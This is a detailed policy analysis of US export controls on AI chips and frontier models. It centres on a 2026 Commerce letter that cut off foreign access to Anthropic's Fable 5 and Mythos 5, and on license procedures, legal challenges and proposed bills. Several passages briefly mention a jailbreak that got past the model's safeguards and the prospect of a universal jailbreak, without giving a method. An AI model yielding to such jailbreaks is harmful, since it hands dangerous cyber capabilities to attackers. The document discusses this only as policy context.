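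Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### What Commerce determined

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, is the notice procedure in the military-intelligence rule. BIS can use this procedure when it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user, including by "diversion". The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

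Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because he could have stated the legal finding without giving the evidence for it.

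Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect when the company receives it, and BIS does not have to publish a rule. Brian Egan, a lawyer, noted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He called this letter's breadth "unprecedented" because it restricted access for all foreign nationals worldwide.

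### Is using a hosted model an export?

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable 5 into its products. It lost access to the model because it employs developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Whether their use of the model was an export depends on what crossed the border. Several situations are easy to confuse:

| What Anthropic does | Is it an export or release of the model? |
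|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a server in Toronto | Yes |
| Lets a Canadian engineer in San Francisco examine the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Lets a developer in Toronto use the hosted model to write software | Not under BIS's published opinions |
| Sends that developer working code for a cyberattack | The model stays put, but the answer might itself be controlled technology |
| Answers millions of prompts from a company that is training a rival model | Disputed |

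Legion's developers were in the third situation. BIS's cloud-computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the view that this is not an export, and all three were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. In January 2026 the House voted to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer, but not the model's weights, source code or design.

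Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. The developer can gain many of the model's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export under the EAR.

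Distillation is a good reason to limit customers who send suspicious volumes of prompts, but not to stop a Canadian developer from getting help with a legal database.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered another legal argument for controlling some uses of a hosted model. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build such software, the answer could be an export even though the model never moved. This is the strongest legal argument for such controls because the user receives the information.

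But it covers only those answers. If the model refuses to write attack code, or a filter blocks it, there is nothing to license, so a ban on all foreign use depends on the safeguards being inadequate. Rozenshtein called Commerce's overall authority "plausible" but thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. In his view, export controls fit the weights best, though controlling only the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

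#### Did Anthropic have to shut the models off?

If BIS's older opinions are right, Anthropic could have argued that the order did not bar foreign customers from using the models. Lutnick required a license for exports, transfers and releases, and under those opinions answering a prompt is none of these. Anthropic could then have kept the weights in the United States, kept foreign employees away from them and left the service running.

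Lutnick evidently meant to restrict use as well. In his June 26 letter, he referred to safeguards that would "permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution to test the narrower reading, that use was not restricted.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked the EAR's exclusion for published software. Commerce could answer that Anthropic never published the weights, but that creates a problem for its main theory. If every user of Fable 5 receives the model, then Anthropic released it to the general public, which looks a lot like publication. If users don't receive the model, it is hard to say what Anthropic exported to them. The exclusion would have helped much less with Mythos 5, which only selected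 organizations could use.

### Can a risk from listed countries justify a worldwide license?

The military-intelligence rule names ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran but not Canada. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it odd that Commerce relied on this rule to restrict everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

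Commerce can point to the word "diversion" to justify a worldwide license. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore or under a false Canadian name, so blocking users who say they are in China would accomplish little. Anthropic's admission that it could not check nationality supports this argument, because it suggests the company could not reliably identify Russian spies either.

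This is a good argument for going beyond the ten countries, but it doesn't explain why Commerce treated all foreign users differently from Americans. An officer with false papers could just as easily pose as an American. Section 744.22(b) is also meant for specific transactions that carry an unacceptable risk, while Lutnick covered every foreign user at once, including people whose employers Anthropic could have checked. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent".

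Commerce could have required Anthropic to verify its customers, or to stop serving resellers that would not identify theirs. It accepted something close to this when it approved a list of Mythos users two weeks later.

### Did the emerging-technology provision apply?

The second provision has no list of countries, so it fits a worldwide requirement better. It also gives this kind of notice, informing a person that a license is required, as an example of an interim control. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

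Under the Act, several agencies identify an emerging technology, with public notice and a chance to comment, before Commerce controls it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it.

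Commerce could argue that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if it had to invite comments first, since a foreign intelligence service could use the model in the meantime. That is a sensible reason for Congress to allow an exception, but it is less persuasive as a reading of a law that ties the controls to technologies the agencies have already identified. Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that an "is informed" letter required no interagency review.

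Even if Commerce satisfied this provision, it would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export. The provision allows controls on exports, reexports and transfers of technology, and calling a model an emerging technology does not make prompting it one of these.

### Would a place on the control list have been sounder?

Commerce could instead have put models like these on the Commerce Control List. In June 2026 the list still contained ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, although BIS was not enforcing it. Enforcing it would have covered copies of Fable 5's weights but not online use of the model.

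Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS thinks it should control but has not yet added to the regular list. BIS used it in January 2020 for certain software that analyzes satellite images, and required a license to export that software to any country except Canada. BIS could have published the abilities or technical features that made a model dangerous and applied the same test to every developer.

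That would have solved some of the problems with the letter. A worldwide requirement would not have depended on a rule about ten countries, and OpenAI or Google could have worked out whether its next model was covered. But Commerce would have needed longer to prepare it, and a precise public description of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. The holding category also would not have settled whether a prompt is an export. To settle that, Commerce would have needed to change the definition of an export or ask Congress for new authority.

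The Treasury Department's sanctions powers reach further in one respect, since its sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the Harvard Law Review essay considers those powers an even weaker basis for the order, because the sanctions law protects "informational materials" and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

### The administration's defense

According to S&P Global (2026), a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler that July about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied. He said the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that this kind of work belonged to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

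Sacks made the more detailed public case for the export control. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that Anthropic had prioritized keeping a consumer product on sale over safety, and that the control was a last resort.

Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, shutting off Fable 5 kept very little from a Chinese intelligence agency, at least with respect to the Amazon findings.

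The administration's best answer is that the particular flaws mattered less than the weakness in the safeguards. Those safeguards restricted a model far more capable than Haiku, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. A government that waits until then may act too late. But Anthropic said the same weakness exists across the industry, so this reasoning would justify stopping every comparable model.

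CAISI's findings are hard to reconcile with the order. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the government has not published the assessment that Kessler described.

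#### Why only Anthropic?

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Just Security notes that these events led people to speculate that the government had singled Anthropic out, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

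Some evidence also suggests that retaliation does not fully explain the order. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, and the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Commerce could have reduced the suspicion by explaining what made Fable 5 more dangerous than competing models.

### How the letter compared with the control on model weights

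The order and the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights both began with a license requirement for the whole world, but they worked very differently:

| | Model weights rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Every developer of a covered closed model | Anthropic |
| Models covered | Those trained with at least 10^26 operations, with some exemptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
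| What needed a license | Sending the weights abroad | In Commerce's view, any foreign person's use of the model |
| Treatment of allies | Exception for companies from 18 countries | No exception |
| Time to comply | About four months | About 90 minutes |
| What happened | BIS never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026 | In force for 18 days |

Under the 2025 rule, a Canadian bank could have used any American model over the internet without restriction. It could also have received the weights of a covered model under the exception for allies if it met the security conditions. But in June 2026, the same bank could not use Fable 5, even for routine work such as checking a spreadsheet.

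The letter was much better suited to an emergency than the 2025 rule. If Commerce had discovered that a hosted model was helping Russian intelligence break into power stations, a control on weights would not have stopped it, and a published rule could have taken months. But under the 2025 rule, developers knew in advance which models needed protection. In 2026, Anthropic didn't learn which models Commerce had restricted until hundreds of millions of people could already use them.

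### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), Section 3 requires national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies must then create a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify. A developer can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get it early.

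The draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House canceled a signing ceremony after Sacks and other technology leaders objected, and that Trump signed the version with the shorter period 12 days later. Some people already worried that a voluntary review would become a license requirement. The final order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

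On June 26, the day Commerce restored some organizations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It had planned a general launch but limited the release at the government's request, and it gave the government the partners' names. The company accepted the delay but did not want such reviews to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

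Commerce got this result without needing an export control. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models for not satisfying one. Kessler connected the two in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

#### Is it a licensing system?

Critics with different politics say the government is in effect requiring approval for AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the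 public can have it.

The description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI wanted to launch and waited for permission, but it is less accurate about the law. A developer that skips the voluntary process commits no offense. To stop a release, Commerce would have to send the developer a letter, which would have all the legal weaknesses of the first one. In a normal licensing system, a company that meets the published conditions can also expect approval. Anthropic, however, had submitted Fable 5 to government testing before its release and still received the letter three days after the release.

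The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were criticizing an "ad-hoc" strategy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the text. Large companies had seen it, but developers of open models had mostly been left out, so even a small developer that wanted to cooperate could not tell whether its model qualified.

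*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, adds that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies that join can still share models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for testing, because the British government's AI Security Institute had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

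Anthropic no longer needs a license to let a customer in Toronto use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The November 2026 rule controls the chips in data centers, not the use of hosted models. A developer can still need a license if it knows it is supporting foreign military intelligence.

The main legal question, whether Commerce can require a license for foreign use of a hosted model, remains open. Legion LegalTech sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, which gave the government grounds to argue that the case was moot. Commerce has not renounced its view that it can require such a license, nor has it written that view into a public rule.

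The voluntary framework also remains secret, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A company can offer a powerful model to the government for testing before launch, but it cannot look up what test result would keep Commerce from sending a letter afterward.

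## Who makes these determinations, and how can they be challenged?

Whether an AI chip needs a license can depend on the State Department's view of a country, the Commerce Department's view of a customer, or what the seller knows. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy can all take part in deciding on a license application. Companies can rarely get a court to reconsider these judgments, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law under which courts review federal agencies' decisions.

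| Question | Who decides | How companies find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is a country under an arms embargo? | State, sometimes because of Congress or the UN Security Council | Federal Register notice |
| Does a country have a high risk of diversion? | Commerce | Published rule, for the first five countries |
| Does a particular company need a license for sales that others can make freely? | Commerce | Private letter to that company |
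| Will a customer probably put the chips to a forbidden use? | The seller, though BIS can dispute its judgment later | The seller's own checks |
| Should a license application succeed? | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy | Notice to the applicant |

The seller is the only one of these decision-makers that the government can fine for getting the answer wrong.

Anyone who wants a determination changed also has to go to the agency that can change it. A bank in Beirut that wants Lebanon removed from Country Group D:5 needs the State Department to change its arms policy, which BIS cannot do. A university in São Paulo that objects to Brazil's inclusion among the five diversion hubs can write to BIS.

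### The steps of a license application

BIS has 90 calendar days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR that governs license reviews. Suppose a seller applies to send 64 H100s to a Malaysian university. Once BIS registers the application, the review can go through six stages:

1. BIS has 9 days to check the classification, ask for missing documents, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the other departments.
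2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the law and the regulation behind its view. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days.
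5. A dissenting department has 5 more days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which also votes within 11 days.
6. A department that still disagrees has 5 days to take the case to the President.

The time limits add up exactly to the total:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90 days

Commerce has an advantage in these disputes because it supplies the chair at all three levels below the President, and the chair at the first level decides alone. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, has to request the first appeal, and the head of the department has to request the second. A Defense Department analyst who suspects that the university is a front would therefore need the Secretary of Defense's personal support to get the case to the Review Board. The applicant can present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, as BIS's *Operating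 Committee (OC)* explains, but only departments can appeal to the next level.

A review can last much longer than 90 days because BIS often pauses the count. It doesn't count the time an applicant spends negotiating conditions, the time officials abroad spend checking the buyer (if they meet certain deadlines), or the time a foreign government takes to give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. Applications for advanced chips can involve all three, which may explain why Nvidia's H200 applications took more than half a year.

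If BIS intends to deny a license, it must notify the applicant within five days of deciding. It has to give the legal basis, any specific reasons it can disclose without harming national security or foreign policy, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice. BIS can also revoke an existing license without notice.

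### "Is informed" letters

BIS can create a license requirement much faster by writing to a single company. In July 2024 it published guidance on these letters and several other kinds that it uses to tell companies and universities about diversion risks. One kind, the "red flag" letter, warns a seller about a customer, and the seller has to resolve the concern before sending that customer more goods. The law firm Venable (2024) notes that BIS will treat a careless response as an aggravating factor in any later penalty case. The letter also makes it much harder for the seller to deny knowing about the customer's plans.

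An "is informed" letter goes further by requiring a license. According to the law firm Steptoe, BIS specifies the items or activities covered, the standard for reviewing applications and how to apply. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as violating any other license requirement, as Hughes Hubbard notes in *BIS Issues Guidance Regarding Expectations for Companies and Universities*.

#### The letters to Nvidia

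On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that at least matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*.

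The government said the restriction addressed the risk of military use. BIS imposed it under section 744.21, the EAR's general rule on military uses, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). That section lets BIS notify a company when it sees an unacceptable risk of such use. Nvidia disclosed the restriction five days later and said it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Its competitor AMD reported new restrictions the same evening, according to Fortune (2022).

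On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license to sell H20s to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy (NVIDIA, 2025). The charge was about as large as ten weeks of H20 sales, which totaled $4.6 billion that quarter.

#### Why Commerce uses letters

Commerce can send a letter without drafting a general rule, publishing it or waiting for comments. A letter also gives customers no time to stockpile. If the government had announced in August 2022 that it would restrict the A100 in October, Chinese companies could have stockpiled the chip before then. According to Just Security, such letters often come before broader public restrictions, as in 2022, when BIS published its first AI chip rule six weeks after the letter.

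The disadvantage is that other companies may not know about the requirement. Nvidia and AMD disclosed their letters because public companies have to tell investors about large risks to their business. A private chip startup usually has no such duty. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so in September 2022 a startup could have sold a chip as fast as the A100 to a civilian laboratory in Shanghai without the license that Nvidia would have needed. Commerce can fix this by identifying every supplier and sending each one a letter.

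### Two departures from the usual process

At a budget hearing in July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler explained why the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic. According to S&P Global, he said "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for these letters as for a license. Commerce can therefore cut off foreign access to an AI model worldwide on its own, even though officials from four departments can examine a sale of 64 chips to a Malaysian university.

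License review protects an online service less well than it protects a chip seller, which can keep its chips in a warehouse while it waits. Kessler could reply that a letter only obliges a company to apply for a license, and that the other departments can review the application. But Anthropic shut its models off for everyone within about 90 minutes, so most of the harm to its customers came before any department could have reviewed an application.

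The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. BIS had gone about nine months without adding anyone to its public Entity List, its longest pause since 2008 according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The pause is consistent with Meeks's complaint, although the trade truce with China may explain it better. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

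The November 2026 rule also departed from normal practice in who wrote it. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, but did not explain why.

Treasury has experience tracing hidden owners because it runs US financial sanctions, but it is not one of the four departments that normally review license applications. The National Security Council works directly for the President, and its staff rarely testify before Congress. Lawmakers who want to know why the rule names Brazil might therefore have to question Kessler about a choice that others made.

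The unusual authorship probably doesn't make the rule invalid. The Export Control Reform Act gives the underlying powers to the President and directs him to use them mainly through Commerce. Commerce issued the rule and named two BIS officials to answer questions about it.

### Can a company sue?

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, and it lets courts overturn decisions that are "arbitrary" or lack a reasonable explanation. The Export Control Reform Act, in a section that PolicyRisk reproduces, exempts export controls from both provisions. A chip company therefore can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that BIS ignored the evidence on Brazil or set the data-center threshold too low.

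Civil penalties are an exception, because Commerce must offer a company a formal hearing before fining it. At the hearing, the company can argue that it didn't need a license. But it first has to make the sale without one and risk prosecution. Few executives would do that to challenge a license requirement, since a willful violation can mean up to 20 years in prison.

Courts can still ask whether Commerce plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a challenge from Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that Commerce had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The court said judges could hear such a claim, but it required a very clear violation of the statute and found the company unlikely to win. Legion LegalTech's June 2026 lawsuit over the Anthropic letter made a broadly similar claim.

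Companies can also bring constitutional claims, because courts don't assume that Congress meant to block them. A company might argue that Commerce denied it due process by keeping the evidence secret. In 2014 the same court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, should have seen the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects in Oregon. But Ralls already owned the projects. A company that wants permission for future exports has a weaker case, since courts have long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries.

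Free speech is a more promising argument for software than for chips. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export license. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the judges reached a decision. An AI developer could make a similar argument about publishing a model's weights. It would have to persuade a court that billions of numbers no person can read are speech, as source code is. The government would reply that it was controlling what the model can do.

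### Comments, advisory opinions and appeals

Although the law doesn't require it, BIS usually invites comments on its chip rules. It issued its main 2022 and 2023 chip rules as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the comment period ends. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2024), BIS did this partly to prevent stockpiling. The November 2026 rule works the same way, so a data center operator in Johor has to comply while arguing that BIS should change the threshold.

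Comments can still lead to corrections, particularly on technical points where companies know more than officials do. In comments on the 50 percent rule for subsidiaries, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) asked Commerce to set up ways for companies to take part while officials are making policy, rather than only comment afterward, and to update the membership of BIS's technical advisory committees. These changes would probably catch some mistakes earlier, but they would also give large chipmakers advance warning of restrictions and more influence over them.

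A company that isn't sure whether it needs a license can request an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to answer within 30 days. For a question about a product's classification, the limit is 14 days. Asking is much safer than guessing, but the government can still change its position. BIS's opinions on cloud computing were still on its website when Commerce restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models.

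After a license denial becomes final, the applicant has 45 days to appeal within Commerce. The Under Secretary who heads BIS, the agency that refused the license, decides the appeal. An appeal can correct a misunderstanding about a buyer, but it is unlikely to change a policy that the Under Secretary supports. Companies can't use it to overturn a regulation. It would also have been an odd way to contest the Anthropic letter, because Under Secretary Kessler would have had to overrule his superior, Howard Lutnick.

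### Was suspending the AI Diffusion Rule itself a rule?

The Export Control Reform Act doesn't exempt BIS from the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rules take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove them through a fast-track procedure. BIS never sent Congress its May 2025 press release on the AI Diffusion Rule, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO that November whether it should have.

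GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, which considered the press release's two announcements separately. The promise to rescind the rule was only a plan, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But the instruction not to enforce the rule took effect immediately for every company the rule covered, and GAO concluded that this instruction was itself a rule.

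Commerce argued that its announcement only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared the announcement to a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO had decided that Congress did not need to review that policy because it left migrants' legal duties unchanged. GAO rejected the comparison because BIS had set aside a whole system of licenses, exceptions and reports. It relied instead on its January 2026 decision about a credit union regulator that had used a press statement to drop a requirement to report certain fees. GAO also quoted Commerce's prediction that not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

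The distinction is less clear than it looks, because the AI Diffusion Rule also remained legally in force. But GAO is right about what companies were likely to do. A seller that read the press release would stop preparing license applications for Poland, as Commerce plainly wanted. If an agency could always cancel a rule by press release, it could avoid both the work of repealing it and any vote in Congress.

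GAO had no power to make BIS enforce the rule, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether agencies have complied with the Act. Warren had GAO's opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. Under Senate practice, printing an opinion there can start the period for a fast vote to disapprove an action that an agency never submitted. Disapproval would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. BIS continued its policy until it formally rescinded the rule in November.

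The decision increased legal uncertainty for sellers. Pillsbury advised them to keep checking sales against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. The November rescission does not clearly excuse earlier sales, though a company could argue that it relied on the government's announcement. The uncertainty was greatest for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that the press release had partly suspended the controls on those sales, but BIS denies this.

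GAO's reasoning would be hard to apply to an "is informed" letter, because the Congressional Review Act excludes rules of "particular applicability" and a letter that restricts one named company closely fits that description. So Commerce may have had to notify Congress before relaxing the chip rules for everyone, but not before restricting Anthropic's models.

### Bills that would write triggers into law

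Four bills would make some of these triggers part of a statute:

| Bill | What would trigger it | Main steps in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use of controlled technology over a network, once Commerce wrote rules for it | Passed the House in January 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | A proposed license to sell advanced chips to China or certain other adversaries | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 |
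| GAIN AI Act | A proposed sale of advanced chips to a country under a US arms embargo | Passed by the Senate in its defense bill in October 2025, but left out of the final law that December |
| Chip Security Act | The export of an advanced chip to any country | Introduced in both houses in May 2025 |

None of the four appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

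The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority over cloud computing. In discussing the January 2026 conditions on chip sales to China, Gibson Dunn wrote that using a chip license to restrict a data center's later customers "approaches the boundary of BIS's mandate". The November 2026 rule depends on a similar approach. The bill would let Commerce regulate the rental of chips directly. That could include chips in Virginia, which the November rule doesn't cover because nobody exports them. The bill would not require a license for any particular customer, so Commerce would still choose the threshold and the countries.

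The AI OVERWATCH Act would require Commerce to tell Congress before licensing advanced chips for China, and lawmakers would have 30 days to try to block the sale. The United States already has a similar procedure for large arms sales. To block a license, Congress would normally need enough votes to override a veto, so the bill's main effects would be delay and publicity. Lawmakers read about the approvals for Alibaba and Tencent months later. Under the bill, they would have learned about them while they could still object.

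The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to embargoed countries. BIS adopted a milder version in January 2026, when it made sellers of H200s to China certify that they were not delaying American orders. BIS can drop that condition by amending a regulation, but if the bill became law, only Congress could repeal its requirement.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported, and sellers to report signs of diversion. Because the requirement is technical, it would apply to chips going to Germany as well as Malaysia. BIS could use the results to check a seller's or buyer's account of where the chips are. But a chip's location alone would not reveal whether a Chinese customer was using it over the internet.

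A more detailed statute could also make Commerce's decisions easier to challenge. Courts now ask only whether the department has clearly exceeded its powers, which the Export Control Reform Act defines broadly. If Congress required 30 days' notice before a license and Commerce gave none, a judge could easily identify the violation. A plaintiff would still need standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy, and a chipmaker that had just received the license would have no reason to sue.

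## How do the designs compare on the same transactions?

An order that is legal under one set of rules can need a license under another. Six of the seven transactions below are orders for 2,000 Nvidia B200s, which total 72 million TPP. The B200 did not exist in October 2022, but using the same chip makes the rules easier to compare.

All the buyers are civilian, and none is on a US restricted-party list. A Malaysian company owns the Malaysian data center and will rent about 556 of its B200s, or 20 million TPP, to an AI developer in Hangzhou. The US cloud company's site in Malaysia has no large Chinese customers. In the last transaction, an American developer copies the weights of a closed model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, to an Indian company's server in Mumbai.

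| Transaction | October 2022 | November 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule as written | As enforced, May 2025 to November 18, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Shanghai | License; denial presumed for a supercomputer, otherwise case by case | License; denial presumed | License; denial presumed | License; denial presumed | License; denial presumed |
| Its Singapore subsidiary | No license | License; denial presumed | License; denial presumed | License; denial presumed, but sellers disputed the requirement until May 31, 2026 | License; denial presumed |
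| Malaysian data center with a Chinese customer | No license | No license | License; approval presumed up to Malaysia's limit | No license | License on two grounds; case by case |
| US cloud company's site in Malaysia | No license | No license | No license if BIS had vetted the company; otherwise approval presumed up to Malaysia's limit | No license | No license, but the seller files monthly reports |
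| French laboratory | No license | No license | No license, after signing a certificate | No license | No license |
| Emirati state-backed company | No license under the published rule | License; approval presumed | License; approval presumed up to the Emirates' limit | License; governments negotiated the terms | License; probably approval presumed, as in 2023 |
| Closed model weights to India | No license | No license | License; denial presumed | No license in practice, apart from the June 2026 letter to Anthropic | No license |

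The October 2022 rule required a license for one of the seven transactions, and the November 2023 rule required one for three. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license for six, or five if BIS had already vetted the cloud company. In practice, three of the transactions required a license after May 2025, and four do now.

### Where the answers differ

The improvement from one design to the next is clearest in the case of the Singapore subsidiary. The headquarters test stopped the Shanghai company from buying through it, while Singapore's other buyers only had to prove who owned them.

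The Malaysian data center is a harder case because its owner isn't Chinese. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license because of the order's size, not the customer in Hangzhou. If the data center had bought only the 556 chips it planned to rent out, the order would have been under the low-volume limit of 26.9 million TPP. Under the current rule, the license requirement depends on the customer, so those 556 chips would need a license even if the data center were in Norway.

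The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the current rule both make it easier for an American cloud company to build in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that, under the Diffusion Rule, middle-group countries could get around their limits by working with cloud companies that Washington had vetted. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur could therefore still have rented plenty of computing power. Malaysian companies that wanted to sell computing power would have lost the most.

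The French laboratory never needs a license, but this depends on its being French and on the size of its order. A laboratory in Warsaw would have needed a license for most of the 2,000 chips under the AI Diffusion Rule, but not under the other rules. A university in São Paulo ordering 16 chips needs a license only under the current rule, because the low-volume exception would have covered it in 2025. The worldwide license was thus stricter than the current rule for large orders from friendly countries and more lenient for small orders from the five countries BIS now considers diversion hubs.

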